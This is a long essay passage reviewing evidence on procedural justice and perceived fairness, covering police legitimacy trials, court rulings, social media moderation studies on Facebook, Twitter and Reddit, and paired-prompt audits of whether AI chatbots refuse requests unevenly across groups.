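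In *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried to repeat the result in Scotland during a Christmas road safety campaign. They paired the country's 20 road policing units and randomly chose one of each pair to use the new approach. Officers in the chosen units had a list of points to cover in their own words and gave each driver a leaflet explaining why the police were stopping cars.

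The results were the opposite of those intended. Ratings of how fairly officers had behaved improved over the campaign in the comparison areas but not in the areas with the leaflet, and satisfaction followed the same pattern. MacQueen and Bradford measured the effect as the change in the leaflet areas minus the change in the comparison areas. If ratings rose by 5 points in the comparison areas and by 1 point in the leaflet areas (invented numbers), the effect would be −4, even though ratings rose in both. The differences were significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. General trust in the police and perceived legitimacy showed no significant change.

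I would not conclude from this that fairness backfires.

Only 816 of the 12,431 drivers who received questionnaires returned them (6.6%), and two comparison units supplied 39% of the replies. At least 80% of respondents gave positive answers to every question about the encounter, which left little room for improvement. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to build rapport, whereas the usual Queensland test was so abrupt that almost any conversation would have been a change. A prepared message may do little for an encounter that is already decent, and could make it worse if it sounds recited.

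Both trials relied on what drivers said. Researchers in Queensland later tested how a letter affected what drivers did, using the state transport department's records of offences. In 2017 about 16,000 drivers received speeding fines after being caught on camera, and roughly half of them, in randomly chosen batches, also got a letter explaining how the authorities set speed limits and spend the fines. Over the next year, drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter were 11% less likely to get another speeding fine. The letter made no difference to younger drivers or to other traffic offences. This is unusually good evidence on rule-following, but the letter also gave the number of people killed and injured in speed-related crashes, so it may have worked by frightening people. Driving records also can't show whether anyone's view of the police had changed.

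### Better policing without more legitimacy

The most thorough test ran for nine months each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, matched 28 officers in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to spend five days learning about Tyler's four elements. The other officer had half a day on patrol tactics. They picked 40 high-crime street segments in each city and randomly assigned half of them to the officers who had the five-day training.

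Observers who didn't know which officers had received the training rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public. Other researchers surveyed residents door to door about the police before and after the trial, but did the second Houston survey by telephone because of the pandemic.

| Outcome | Trained officers or their streets, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Voice, as observers scored it | d = 0.39 |
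| Respect | d = 0.27 |
| Neutrality | d = 0.22 |
| Disrespect | d = −0.51 |
| Arrests | more than 60% fewer |
| Recorded crime during the trial | 14% lower |
| Residents' belief that police harass people | d = −0.47 |
| Residents' belief that police use too much force | d = −0.34 |
| Residents' view of police fairness | no significant difference |
| Residents' view of police legitimacy | no significant difference |

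The training changed how officers behaved, and crime fell, but residents did not come to see the police as more legitimate, either on their own street or across the city. Weisburd and colleagues say this doesn't support the theory's claim that fair treatment leads people to obey by making the police seem more legitimate.

One possible reason is that the training was too diluted for residents to notice. The trained officers provided only about half of all police time on their streets in Tucson and Cambridge, and about 61% in Houston. But residents noticed less harassment and less force in the same surveys, so dilution can't fully explain the result. People may revise their opinion of what the police do on their street much faster than their opinion of the police's right to give orders.

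The fall in crime is also less certain than the change in officers' conduct. Recorded crime depends partly on officers writing reports. Calls from the public don't depend on those reports, and they did not fall significantly. If crime did fall, it may be because a small number of offenders who met the trained officers often committed fewer crimes. A household survey would mostly miss these offenders, so their view of the police could have changed without affecting the residents' average.

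Some of the other evidence supports this. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, a systematic review of programmes meant to make policing fairer, found improvements on every outcome it examined, all statistically significant except the one in legitimacy. In New Haven, Connecticut, a single friendly encounter with a uniformed officer did improve residents' attitudes, including their view of police legitimacy, for up to 21 days. The officers weren't enforcing anything, so the result is better evidence about friendliness than about fair decisions.

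### The dispute over cause

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (Telep also worked on the three-city trial) argued that nobody had shown that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law. They updated the argument in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). The causal path would require a policy to make officers treat people more fairly, which would lead people to see the police as more legitimate and then to break the law less. Nagin and Telep found many associations between these steps but not evidence for the whole sequence.

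Tyler replied in 2017. According to Nagin and Telep, he took their objection to be the methodological one that no randomised experiment had shown a fall in crime, but they say it is more fundamental. They argue that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of history, culture, neighbourhood and family, so one polite traffic stop is unlikely to change them much. They also argue that laws against violence and theft already have such wide support that few people would start robbing others because an officer was rude. A policy assessment by the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, cites research in several cities that fits this second argument. People reported high obedience to the law even where their opinion of the police was very low.

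Tyler and researchers who share his view have answers to some of this. Tyler (2015) argues that perceived legitimacy shapes behaviour such as obeying the law and cooperating with the police at least as well as fear of punishment does. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that the alternative, threatening punishment, can weaken people's own commitment to the rules. In a thesis, Posch analyses the Scottish trial and several new experiments using a statistical method designed to trace causes through intermediate steps, and concludes that procedural justice does play a central part.

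When results from many surveys are pooled, the direct link between perceived fairness and obeying the law is fairly weak, and it disappears in studies that follow the same people over time. The links from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to obedience are more robust. But *The limits of procedural justice* points out that thirty years of such associations provide little evidence that deliberately making policing fairer will substantially increase cooperation, or that fair procedures matter more than fair outcomes.

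A 2023 analysis of 123 studies, covering 200,966 people, found that the link between fair treatment and police legitimacy was no weaker among people who identified less with a group, although identification accounted for part of the link. The group-value model, by contrast, implies that fairness should matter less to people who feel no tie to the authority. If the finding holds beyond the police, chatbot users may care about fair treatment from a company even if they feel no tie to it.

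Nagin and Telep's objections also apply differently to chatbots. Chatbots are too new for families to have passed down stories about how they were treated, so a few recent experiences could matter more than they do with the police. But people do bring older opinions about big technology companies and politics. The argument about crime applies less well, because few people have a settled moral objection to most of what chatbots refuse.

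### Accepting a court's decision

Litigants in some court cases face a choice much like the one a chatbot user has after a refusal. In certain US federal courts, an arbitrator hears a dispute and proposes an award, and each side can accept it or demand a full trial. In a 1993 study, Allan Lind and colleagues found that litigants who thought the hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award. These were real decisions with money at stake, so they are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire about intentions. But nobody assigned the litigants to fair or unfair hearings, and those who had good reason to be content with the award may have judged the hearing fairer for that reason.

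The US Supreme Court is a harder case for the theory, since it cannot directly make people accept its rulings and most Americans never appear before it. The exchange between Gibson and Tyler described earlier was about whether people would go along with this court's rulings when they disliked them. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* judged both sides persuasive but found that neither had conclusive evidence about whether legitimacy or the belief in fair procedures came first.

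A later dispute bears more directly on even-handedness. Gibson long held that the Court has a reservoir of goodwill, based on broad support for democratic institutions and the belief that judges aren't ordinary politicians, so an unpopular ruling does the Court little harm. In 2013 the political scientists Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued that people's view of the Court's legitimacy depends a good deal on whether they think its rulings match their own ideology. Gibson himself later found that the 2022 *Dobbs* ruling, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, had reduced support for the Court by a sizeable amount.

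That result suggests that agreement with outcomes matters more than perceived impartiality, but the two are hard to separate. Someone who thinks *Dobbs* was wrong may also conclude that the justices decided it for political reasons, and then lose faith in the Court because it seems partial. Surveys record both opinions at once. Similarly, a user who resents a chatbot's refusal could decide that the company is biased, and it would take an experiment to tell whether the resentment or the perceived bias reduced the user's trust.

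### Neutrality without the politeness

Most of these studies combine neutrality with courtesy and a chance to speak. Even in the three-city trial, observers measured neutrality one encounter at a time, so the results can't show whether an officer treated Black and white residents alike. Experiments with written scenarios could separate these elements, but they need careful wording, because a story about a rude officer may also lead readers to suspect that the officer is racist or that the stop was illegal. *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice* (Nivette, Nägel and Stan, 2024) reviewed 20 publications of this kind, partly to see how far their designs dealt with this problem.

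Speed cameras provide a rough way to isolate neutrality, because they remove the effect of an officer's politeness. When researchers asked 237 young drivers in Queensland about the cameras, neutrality was the only one of the four elements related to how much they said they sped. But British drivers who regarded cameras as consistent still found them unfair, partly because cameras give drivers no chance to explain.

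In *‘To whom am I speaking?’*, Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025) had people read an online chat between a crime victim and a police operator. Some were told that the operator was human and others that it was a chatbot, but the wording was the same. People preferred the human and thought the human's explanations clearer, but they rated the two about equally for neutrality. Unlike the AI in Choi and Chao's experiments, the chatbot gained no advantage from being a machine. People also responded better when the police sent an officer than when they merely recorded the crime.

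### Bias in favour of one's own side

People who object to uneven treatment itself should mind it even when it benefits them. But if people mind only when they lose by it, a chatbot that favours one political side will annoy only the other side.

The 2002 New York survey offers some evidence for the first possibility. White and Black residents who thought the police distributed their services unfairly saw the police as less legitimate, though there was no such link among Hispanic residents. Some of the white respondents may have been objecting to an arrangement that favoured people like them, but others may have thought that white residents or their own neighbourhood were losing out, so this evidence is weak. The coin-toss experiments described earlier are also suggestive, since winners thought the toss less fair when they had made it themselves.

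None of the police trials varied which group the officers favoured, and it would be hard to justify telling officers to favour one. An experiment could vary this safely by using written scenarios. Half the participants would read that an authority had been lenient with their own group and strict with the other, and half would read the reverse. The tone and the result of the participant's own case would be the same in both versions.

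Such an experiment would need to report each side separately. Suppose bias lowers an authority's legitimacy by 10 points among the people it hurts and raises it by 4 among the people it helps. In an evenly divided public, the average falls by only 3 points. It would fall by the same amount if both sides objected mildly on principle, but the authority would have different reasons to worry in each case.

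## Evidence from content moderation on social media

Social media companies record which users break their rules and when. Researchers with access to those records can ask people how fairly a company treated them and then see whether they break the rules again, which is rarely possible with drivers or city residents. Moderation also resembles a chatbot's refusal more closely than a traffic stop does. In both cases, a private company applies its own rules to what people write, software makes many of the decisions, and the user usually doesn't interact with a person.

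Content moderation on social media only partly resembles a chatbot's refusal. A platform takes down something the user has already published, while a chatbot only withholds help. Platform users can also find similar posts that are still up, so they have much more to compare their own treatment with than chatbot users do.

### Perceived fairness and later violations on Facebook

Tyler and Meares carried out an early study of this kind at Facebook with the researcher Matt Katsaros and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, and published it in 2021. They surveyed people whose posts Facebook had recently taken down for breaking its rules, and matched their answers with their violations before and after the survey. People who thought Facebook had treated them fairly broke fewer rules afterwards, even when the researchers held past violations constant. According to SMGI, which Katsaros directs, the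 pattern was the same for nudity, harassment and other kinds of violation.

This survey has the weakness that Nagin and Telep found in research on the police, because whatever makes people think well of Facebook might also make them behave well on it. The team therefore also ran an experiment in which they sent extra material to randomly chosen users during the week after one of their posts was removed. These users broke slightly fewer rules and filed fewer appeals than those who got nothing extra.

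It is less clear what the experiment tested, because descriptions of its material differ. In the Reimagining the Internet interview, Tyler describes images stressing that Facebook's procedures were fair, but SMGI describes a lesson in the rules. A lesson could reduce violations just by telling people what not to post, whether or not they thought Facebook had the right to forbid it.

An experiment on Reddit makes this simpler explanation more plausible. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) describes how the researcher Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of Reddit's science forum to display a reminder of its rules. Posts then became more likely to follow the rules, and newcomers became more willing to post. Few of those newcomers can have already had a post removed and resented it, so the reminder probably worked by telling them what the rules were.

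The fall in appeals on Facebook is also ambiguous. It could mean that more people accept removals, or that more people have decided that appealing is pointless.

Tyler regards the survey and the experiment together as very strong support for the theory. The experiment shows that a company can reduce violations a little without threatening anyone, but not that greater legitimacy caused the reduction.

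### Twitter's rule-breakers

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, repeated the survey on Twitter and published much more detail. They looked for users in mainly English-speaking countries who had broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse, or promoting suicide and self-harm within the previous 30 days. Twitter showed an invitation to 186,405 of them, of whom 10,487 (5.6%) began the survey and 6,385 finished it. Twitter also supplied records of each person's violations for the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it.

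When asked why they had posted the tweet, 32.8% of these people said they thought it was appropriate, 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else, and only 1.6% said they wanted to hurt someone. A quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure, although Twitter had told all of them within the past month that they had broken a rule.

Twitter didn't delete the offending tweets itself. It locked users out until they acknowledged the violation and deleted the tweet. The survey asked whether this process was fair overall, whether the user agreed with the decision, and how far the user accepted seven statements about procedure, which the researchers combined into one score. They then fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions that estimates several steps at once. In standard deviations, as in the New York surveys, the links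 were:

- procedural score → overall fairness: 0.52
- agreement with the decision → overall fairness: 0.35
- overall fairness → reoffending: −0.05
- earlier violations → reoffending: 0.13

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the link between fairness and reoffending: −0.05 in the abstract and text, but −0.07 in the diagram of the same model. A diagram of a larger model, which also includes how much users value safety and free speech, gives −0.06.

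Whether the correct coefficient is −0.05 or −0.07 makes little difference. Twitter recorded at least one new violation for 22% of respondents in the 90 days after the survey, and a yes-or-no outcome with that average has a standard deviation of about 0.42. With a coefficient of −0.05, someone who rated fairness one standard deviation higher would be about 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend (0.05 × 0.42 ≈ 0.02), a drop from 22% to 20%. With −0.07, the drop would be about 3 points, to 19%.

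The model explained 64% of the variation in how fair people thought the process was, but only about 3% of the variation in reoffending. Opinions about fairness are much easier to predict from other opinions on the same questionnaire than behaviour is, and the survey did not measure most of the factors that determine whether someone posts another abusive tweet.

Katsaros and colleagues conclude that process matters more than agreement with the decision. That is a reasonable reading of the 0.52 and the 0.35, but both figures are about what people call fair, and any resulting change in behaviour depends on the weak link between fairness and reoffending. If that link is −0.05, a one-standard-deviation rise in the procedural score would lower the chance of reoffending by about 1.1 percentage points (0.52 × 0.05 × 0.42). The same rise in agreement would lower it by about 0.7 points, and a company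 could hardly notice the difference of about 0.4 points.

A separate regression in the appendix supports the paper's conclusion better. It relates reoffending directly to procedure and agreement, along with age, education and other factors. The coefficient is −0.07 for the procedural score and 0.02 for agreement, and the coefficient for agreement is not statistically significant.

Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that fairer treatment caused the better behaviour. In the larger model, how much people valued feeling safe on Twitter was at least as closely linked to reoffending (−0.08) as fairness was (−0.06). People who want a civil platform may both approve of enforcement and be less inclined to post abuse. The survey also didn't measure perceived legitimacy, so it can't show whether fairness affects behaviour by increasing legitimacy.

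The survey also missed people who had left Twitter in anger, or whose accounts Twitter had closed for further violations, because they never saw the invitation. If unfair treatment drives people off the platform, this group would include many of the people it affected most. Twitter paid for much of the study, and Katsaros and Meares were part-time advisers to the company at the time.

### Whether Twitter "treats everyone the same"

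One of the seven statements on procedure was about even-handedness: "Twitter treats everyone the same when it asks people to remove their Tweets." The researchers matched the answers with Twitter's records, which allowed a rare direct comparison between a belief in uneven enforcement and what people later did.

| Statement, shortened | Average agreement (1 to 5) | Correlation with overall fairness | Correlation with reoffending |
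|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter treated me with respect | 2.51 | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| I understand why it asked me to remove the tweet | 2.57 | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| It considers my feedback on the rules | 2.02 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| It considered my point of view | 1.63 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| It clearly explained its decision | 2.53 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| It treats everyone the same | 1.87 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| It let me give my point of view | 1.88 | 0.42 | −0.03 |

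Most of these rule-breakers already thought enforcement was uneven. They averaged 1.87 on this scale, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 2 means "somewhat disagree". Yet Twitter recorded no further violation within three months for 78% of the people who began the survey. People can evidently believe that a company enforces its rules unevenly and still follow them, although some may have broken the rules again without being caught.

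People who thought Twitter treated everyone the same reoffended slightly less. The correlation of −0.07 is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this size, but its square is only about 0.005, meaning that this belief is associated with about 0.5% of the variation in reoffending.

The seven statements can't be reliably ranked by the last column. About 6,600 people answered each question, so each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, and the figures don't separate one belief from another. Respect had the highest correlations, which surprised Katsaros and colleagues because nobody from Twitter normally talks to users whose tweets break the rules. They suggest that the silence may feel disrespectful. Alternatively, people who were angry about losing a tweet may have rated Twitter low on everything, in which case "treats everyone the same" partly measures anger.

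The statement doesn't name any group, either. Some people may have been thinking of political bias, and others of the leniency they think celebrities get.

### When agreeing with the decision matters more

Pan and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In their experiment on Facebook moderation, described earlier, agreement with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it. They chose each post and decision at random, and adapted their questions about legitimacy from ones Gibson developed for courts.

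The researchers expected people to see juries of users and expert panels as the most legitimate moderators, because both seem more independent of the company. Participants did rate expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms, but also as more legitimate than juries. They regarded algorithms as impartial, but this didn't make up for the lack of human judgement, and their acceptance of an algorithm's decisions depended on factors such as human oversight.

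These results conflict less than they seem to, because "process" meant different things in the two studies. Pan and colleagues changed only the description of who had made the decision. Their experiment did not involve treating participants politely or rudely, or ignoring their side of the story. Katsaros and colleagues asked about those things. People may care a good deal about how a decision-maker treats them but little about who the decision-maker is.

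The studies also measured different things. Twitter's users rated whether the process was fair, and questions about parts of a process unsurprisingly predict that rating better than a question about the decision. Pan and colleagues asked about the legitimacy of an institution, which leaves more room for the outcome to matter.

Pan and colleagues' experiment also assigned processes at random, so disliking a decision could not change which process a participant had read about. Twitter users who disliked a decision could easily have described the process differently as a result. A user who is furious about losing a tweet may deny that Twitter explained itself even if the explanation was clear. Some of the outcome's influence would then be counted as the influence of procedure, making the 0.52 too high.

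Most respondents on Twitter disagreed with the decision, with an average agreement of 1.90 out of 5. But their agreement still varied more than the procedural score, with a standard deviation of 1.28 compared with 1.04, so the result can't be explained by agreement varying too little to predict anything.

Perceived fairness probably also depends on whose post is at stake. The Twitter users judged their own punishment, while Pan and colleagues' participants looked at other people's posts. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) also asked onlookers, showing 200 American users invented cases in which Twitter or Reddit had removed a post and either warned or permanently banned its author. The average fairness ratings ranged from 3.65 to 4.72 out of 5, far more favourable than people tend to be about losing their own posts. But the researchers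 wrote the posts to break the rules plainly, which must account for some of the approval.

Their results also support Pan and colleagues' main finding. Participants rated the fairness of a ban at 4.39 on one platform and 4.72 on the other when the post was about terrorism, compared with 3.65 and 3.83 when it was racist or sexist but legal. Moderators imposed a ban in both cases, so participants' judgement of fairness depended on whether they thought the punishment suited the offence. Warnings got about the same ratings for both kinds of post.

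This suggests that two audiences may react differently to the same chatbot refusal. Someone whose request the chatbot has just declined is in roughly the same position as the Twitter users, so a clear reason and a respectful tone may help. An onlooker who sees a screenshot of the refusal will probably judge it mainly by whether the chatbot should have written the poem.

### What people assume when nobody explains

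Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed Reddit users within hours of their posts being removed. Only 8.2% of those contacted replied, which left 907 usable responses. About 60% of respondents thought the removal was unfair, and 24% thought it was fair.

The volunteers who moderate each subreddit don't have to tell anyone when they remove a post. Among the respondents, 42% hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers messaged them. Of those who left written comments, 37% said they didn't understand why the moderators had removed their post.

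Users who had lost political posts without notice often suspected that the moderators were politically biased or silenced dissenting views. One who had heard nothing from the moderators wrote that they "just got punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions". Jhaver and colleagues had no way to check whether such users were right. But users need little evidence to suspect bias, because they can't tell a silent removal for a formatting mistake from one for the wrong politics. When a chatbot refuses a request without explanation, the user likewise has to guess the reason.

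Users who received an explanation were considerably more likely to think the removal fair (a standardised coefficient of 0.384) and slightly more likely to say they would post again (0.088). It mattered whether the explanation contained anything new to them, but whether they thought a person or a bot had sent it made no detectable difference. These are again associations, and moderators who explain removals may also make better decisions.

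Among users who had noticed that a subreddit had rules, those who found the rules clear were more likely to consider the removal fair (0.170), but those who said they had read them before posting were less likely to (−0.314). The paper's abstract reports the opposite about reading the rules, and Katsaros and colleagues repeat the abstract's claim in their own paper.

Jhaver and colleagues explain this by saying that some users had tried to follow the rules and lost the post anyway, or had found the rules too vague to follow. If they are right, publishing rules raises expectations that a company then has to meet. If a chatbot company publishes detailed guidelines and its model departs from them, the users who know the guidelines best could be the most annoyed.

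Some survey respondents also thought a removal was fair but had no intention of changing their behavior. One kept posting inappropriate material in a subreddit for fans of a football team he hated, even though moderators repeatedly removed it. Another was trying to make converts and thought the effort worthwhile if one person repented. These users accepted the moderators' decisions as fair but kept breaking the rules, much like a chatbot user who agrees that a refusal is reasonable and rewords the request anyway.

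This survey measured only intentions, so some of the same researchers studied behaviour in 32 million Reddit posts. According to SMGI's summary, people who got an explanation for a removal later had fewer posts removed. The researchers estimated that explaining every removal would reduce the chance of later removals by 20%. Explanations worked better as full comments than as short tags, and those from bots worked as well as those from humans. The analysis was not an experiment, but it suggests that software, perhaps including chatbots, can deliver a useful explanation.

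Explanations for removals may also affect people whose own posts weren't removed. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), a study of 85.5 million posts in two large subreddits, found that seeing the explanation for someone else's removal led people to post more. Other people don't see a refusal in a private AI chat unless the user shares it.

More recent work on Reddit makes it harder to recommend one wording for every case. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) examines 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. The link between a message's wording and what users did next depended on why moderators had stepped in. For one difference in style, the link ran in opposite directions when the reason was an account problem and when it was spam.

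### Rule-following without any change of heart

Enforcement can also work on people who don't think it is fair. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) studied Facebook's automatic deletion of comments. Facebook's software scores how likely each comment is to break the rules and deletes those that score above a cut-off. Comments just above and just below the cut-off are much alike, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. People whose comments were deleted gradually went back to posting as often as before, but they broke the rules less, as did other people in the same thread.

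Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports a similar result from Reddit, where users tended to break fewer rules after moderators removed one of their posts. Reddit moderators removed over 204 million posts in the first half of 2025.

A fall in violations after a removal doesn't show that users regard the company as legitimate, because they may only have learned what the rules forbid or decided that breaking them wastes their time. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* also cautions that users in studies of this kind had received information about appeals and future penalties, so removal may reduce violations only when it comes with some elements of a fair procedure.

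In one respect, deleting a post teaches users the rules better than a chatbot's refusal does, because they lose more work. Someone who spends half an hour writing a post that moderators then remove has a good reason to check the rules next time, while a chatbot user loses a few seconds and can try again at once.

### Why one group can lose more posts

Many complaints about uneven moderation are based on whose posts are removed. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users and found that political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other users.

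However, the three groups had lost different kinds of posts. Conservatives mostly described posts that broke the platforms' rules, such as hate speech and misinformation about Covid. Transgender users often described posts that followed the rules but that platforms had removed as adult content, and Black users often described posts about racism. Haimson and colleagues relied on users to describe their own posts, which people tend to remember charitably. Still, all three groups had reason to feel singled out, and a simple count of removals would have hidden the differences between their cases.

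Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues examined the conservative case more closely in *Nature* in 2024. They followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US presidential election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

Judgements about which sites are low-quality may depend on who makes them. Mosleh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then from Republicans alone, and the difference remained. They found similar differences in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

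So an even-handed rule against misinformation would probably have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters. This doesn't show that Twitter's enforcement *was* even-handed, because a biased company would also have suspended more of them. The technology blog Techdirt went somewhat further than this evidence allows when it claimed in the headline of *Researchers Confirm* that moderation targets "dangerous nonsense" and not ideology. Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship*, a more careful review of the research, found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more heavily because of their views.

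Equal treatment can produce unequal totals, as with the toxic requests described earlier, and the totals also hide mistakes. In another invented example, two groups each write 1,000 posts. In group A, 10% of the posts break the rules, and in group B, 4% do. The platform catches 90% of violations and mistakenly removes 1% of innocent posts, whichever group they come from. The removals are then

- for group A: 100 × 90% + 900 × 1% = 90 + 9 = 99
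- for group B: 40 × 90% + 960 × 1% = 36 + 9.6 ≈ 46

Group A loses more than twice as many posts as group B, but group B also has a grievance, because about 21% of its removals are mistakes (9.6 of 45.6), compared with 9% of group A's. An honest member of group B who looks only at friends' posts that the platform removed will see a much higher proportion of mistakes than an honest member of group A would.

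Now suppose the platform does treat the groups differently. For example, it misreads group B's slang and removes 6.6% of that group's innocent posts instead of 1%.

| | Group A | Group B, treated the same | Group B, treated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 90 | 36 | 36 |
| Innocent posts removed | 9 | 9.6 | 63 |
| All removals | 99 | 46 | 99 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 9% | 21% | 64% |

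An innocent post from group B is more than six times as likely to be removed as one from group A, even though the totals are now equal and anyone who judged the platform by them would call it fair. The transgender and Black respondents in Haimson and colleagues' study describe something like this last column, while Mosleh and colleagues' data fit the first two.

Telling these cases apart requires checking a sample of posts from each group, including the ones the platform left up, and deciding which of them broke the rules. Outsiders can seldom do that on social media, because the removed posts are gone. Users can't do it either, because they see only their own removals and those their friends complain about, and their friends tend to share their politics.

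### Belief in political censorship

In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2024, more than eight in ten Americans thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censor political opinions they object to. About nine in ten Republicans thought so, as did about three-quarters of Democrats.

The question doesn't distinguish one-sided censorship from equal censorship of left and right, since either would warrant a "yes". Belief that the companies favour one side was less common. Fewer than half of respondents thought big technology companies favoured liberals over conservatives, and far fewer thought the opposite.

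Democrats had also grown more suspicious since Pew's survey in 2022. Between the two surveys, Elon Musk, who often criticized what he saw as censorship of conservatives, had bought Twitter. Pew's figures can't show that he was the reason, but it would make sense for people to pay attention to who owns a platform when they can't see how it applies its rules. Republicans who distrusted Twitter's old moderators may not trust Community Notes either, because it flags their side more often, as Renault and colleagues found.

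## Audits of whether AI systems refuse unevenly

A chatbot is easier to check for uneven treatment than a social media platform, because anyone can send it the same request twice with one name changed. Researchers have done this with dozens of models and found uneven refusals in many of them, but the gaps vary so much between models that one model's results are of little use in predicting another's.

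### How a paired-prompt test works

A researcher running a paired-prompt test takes five steps:

1. Write a set of requests with a blank for the group or name, such as "Write a limerick mocking ___".
2. Fill the blank with group A and then with group B, leaving every other word alone.
3. Send each version to the model in a new conversation, with the same settings.
4. Label each response as a refusal or an answer.
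5. Count the pairs in which the model refused one version and answered the other.

Suppose a researcher does this with 200 pairs and gets these (invented) results:

| | Answered for B | Refused for B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered for A** | 152 | 4 |
| **Refused for A** | 14 | 30 |

The model refused 44 requests about group A (22%) and 34 about group B (17%). In 182 pairs it treated both groups alike, so those pairs don't show which group it favours. That leaves 18 mismatched pairs. If the model is even-handed, each mismatch is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is

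(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015

where the five numbers in brackets are the ways of getting 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads. A split of 14 to 4 against group B would have been just as suspicious, so the researcher doubles the figure and gets a p-value of about 0.03. In other words, an even-handed model would produce a split at least this lopsided about 3% of the time. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test.

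The pairing matters a great deal. If the researcher treated the two sets of requests as unrelated and compared 44 refusals out of 200 with 34 out of 200, the p-value would be about 0.21 and the gap would look like chance.

Identical requests can also get mismatched responses. Larsen found that even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, between 5% and 12% of harmful requests got different labels on different runs, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Some of the disagreement came from the labelling model. An auditor therefore needs to send the same version twice and see how often the two responses disagree. If they disagree in 20 pairs out of 200, 18 mismatches between groups are not unusual, and only their 14-to-4 split counts as evidence.

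Repeating one pair 200 times is no substitute for testing 200 different pairs. It can show that a model treats two particular sentences differently, but the cause may be a quirk of those sentences. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), for example, asked models to assess patients' pain, changing only the patient's race and sex. The one apparent pattern in its first set of cases seemed to come from a single name, and the paper recommends using several names per group. Its larger test, of 24 model configurations on 50 cases written by clinicians, found no disparity of the kind that researchers have documented in human assessments of pain.

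The wording has to match for the same reason. If one version asks for an "attack" on a politician and the other for a "joke", the difference in wording may explain the refusal. Some differences cannot be removed, because two real presidents have different histories and swapping their names also changes the facts behind the request.

An audit that compares many groups is likely to find some differences by chance. Comparing 41 groups with one another takes 820 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold an auditor should expect about 41 "significant" differences even if the model is perfectly even-handed. Auditors who make that many comparisons need a stricter threshold.

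### Why tests of slant can miss refusals

An audit can measure whether a model refuses or which side its answers favour (slant), and the two need separate tests. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models questions about people with mental health conditions, describing the people as American in half the questions and as North Korean in the other half. Only Llama 3.1 8B ever refused, declining 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of questions, about what action to take, the figures were 58 and 33.

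Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, so they can't detect when a model refuses one group more often than another. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran seven scoring tools on them. The tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated polite refusals as unbiased, which made the group refused more often look less badly treated. One tool, a list of hurtful words, seemed to detect the gap only because the list included "can" and the software matched it in "I can't".

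Even a better tool couldn't detect uneven refusals if it evaluated one response at a time, because unevenness is a difference between two sets of responses. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside any score for slant.

Refusals are easy to miscount. The software used to detect them looked for phrases such as "I can't", and at first it missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because the model's output used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Correcting the error raised the refusal rate for North Koreans in the second set from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for Americans.

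### The group a request is about

Khorramrouz and Levy ran the largest straightforward paired test, reported in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. They took 800 templates asking for hostile text, such as an essay on why members of some group shouldn't hold important jobs, and filled in each one with 41 different groups in turn. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

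Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Christians and atheists were also near the bottom. Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities for every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. Khorramrouz and Levy tried "Jewish people" in place of "Jews" to check whether the wording was responsible, and found no significant difference.

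The exception was gender in GPT-4o, where refusal rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.087). The other models refused hostile requests about transgender people more often than those about men or women. Khorramrouz and Levy used a chi-square test, which ignores the pairing, so a paired test on the same responses might have found a significant difference.

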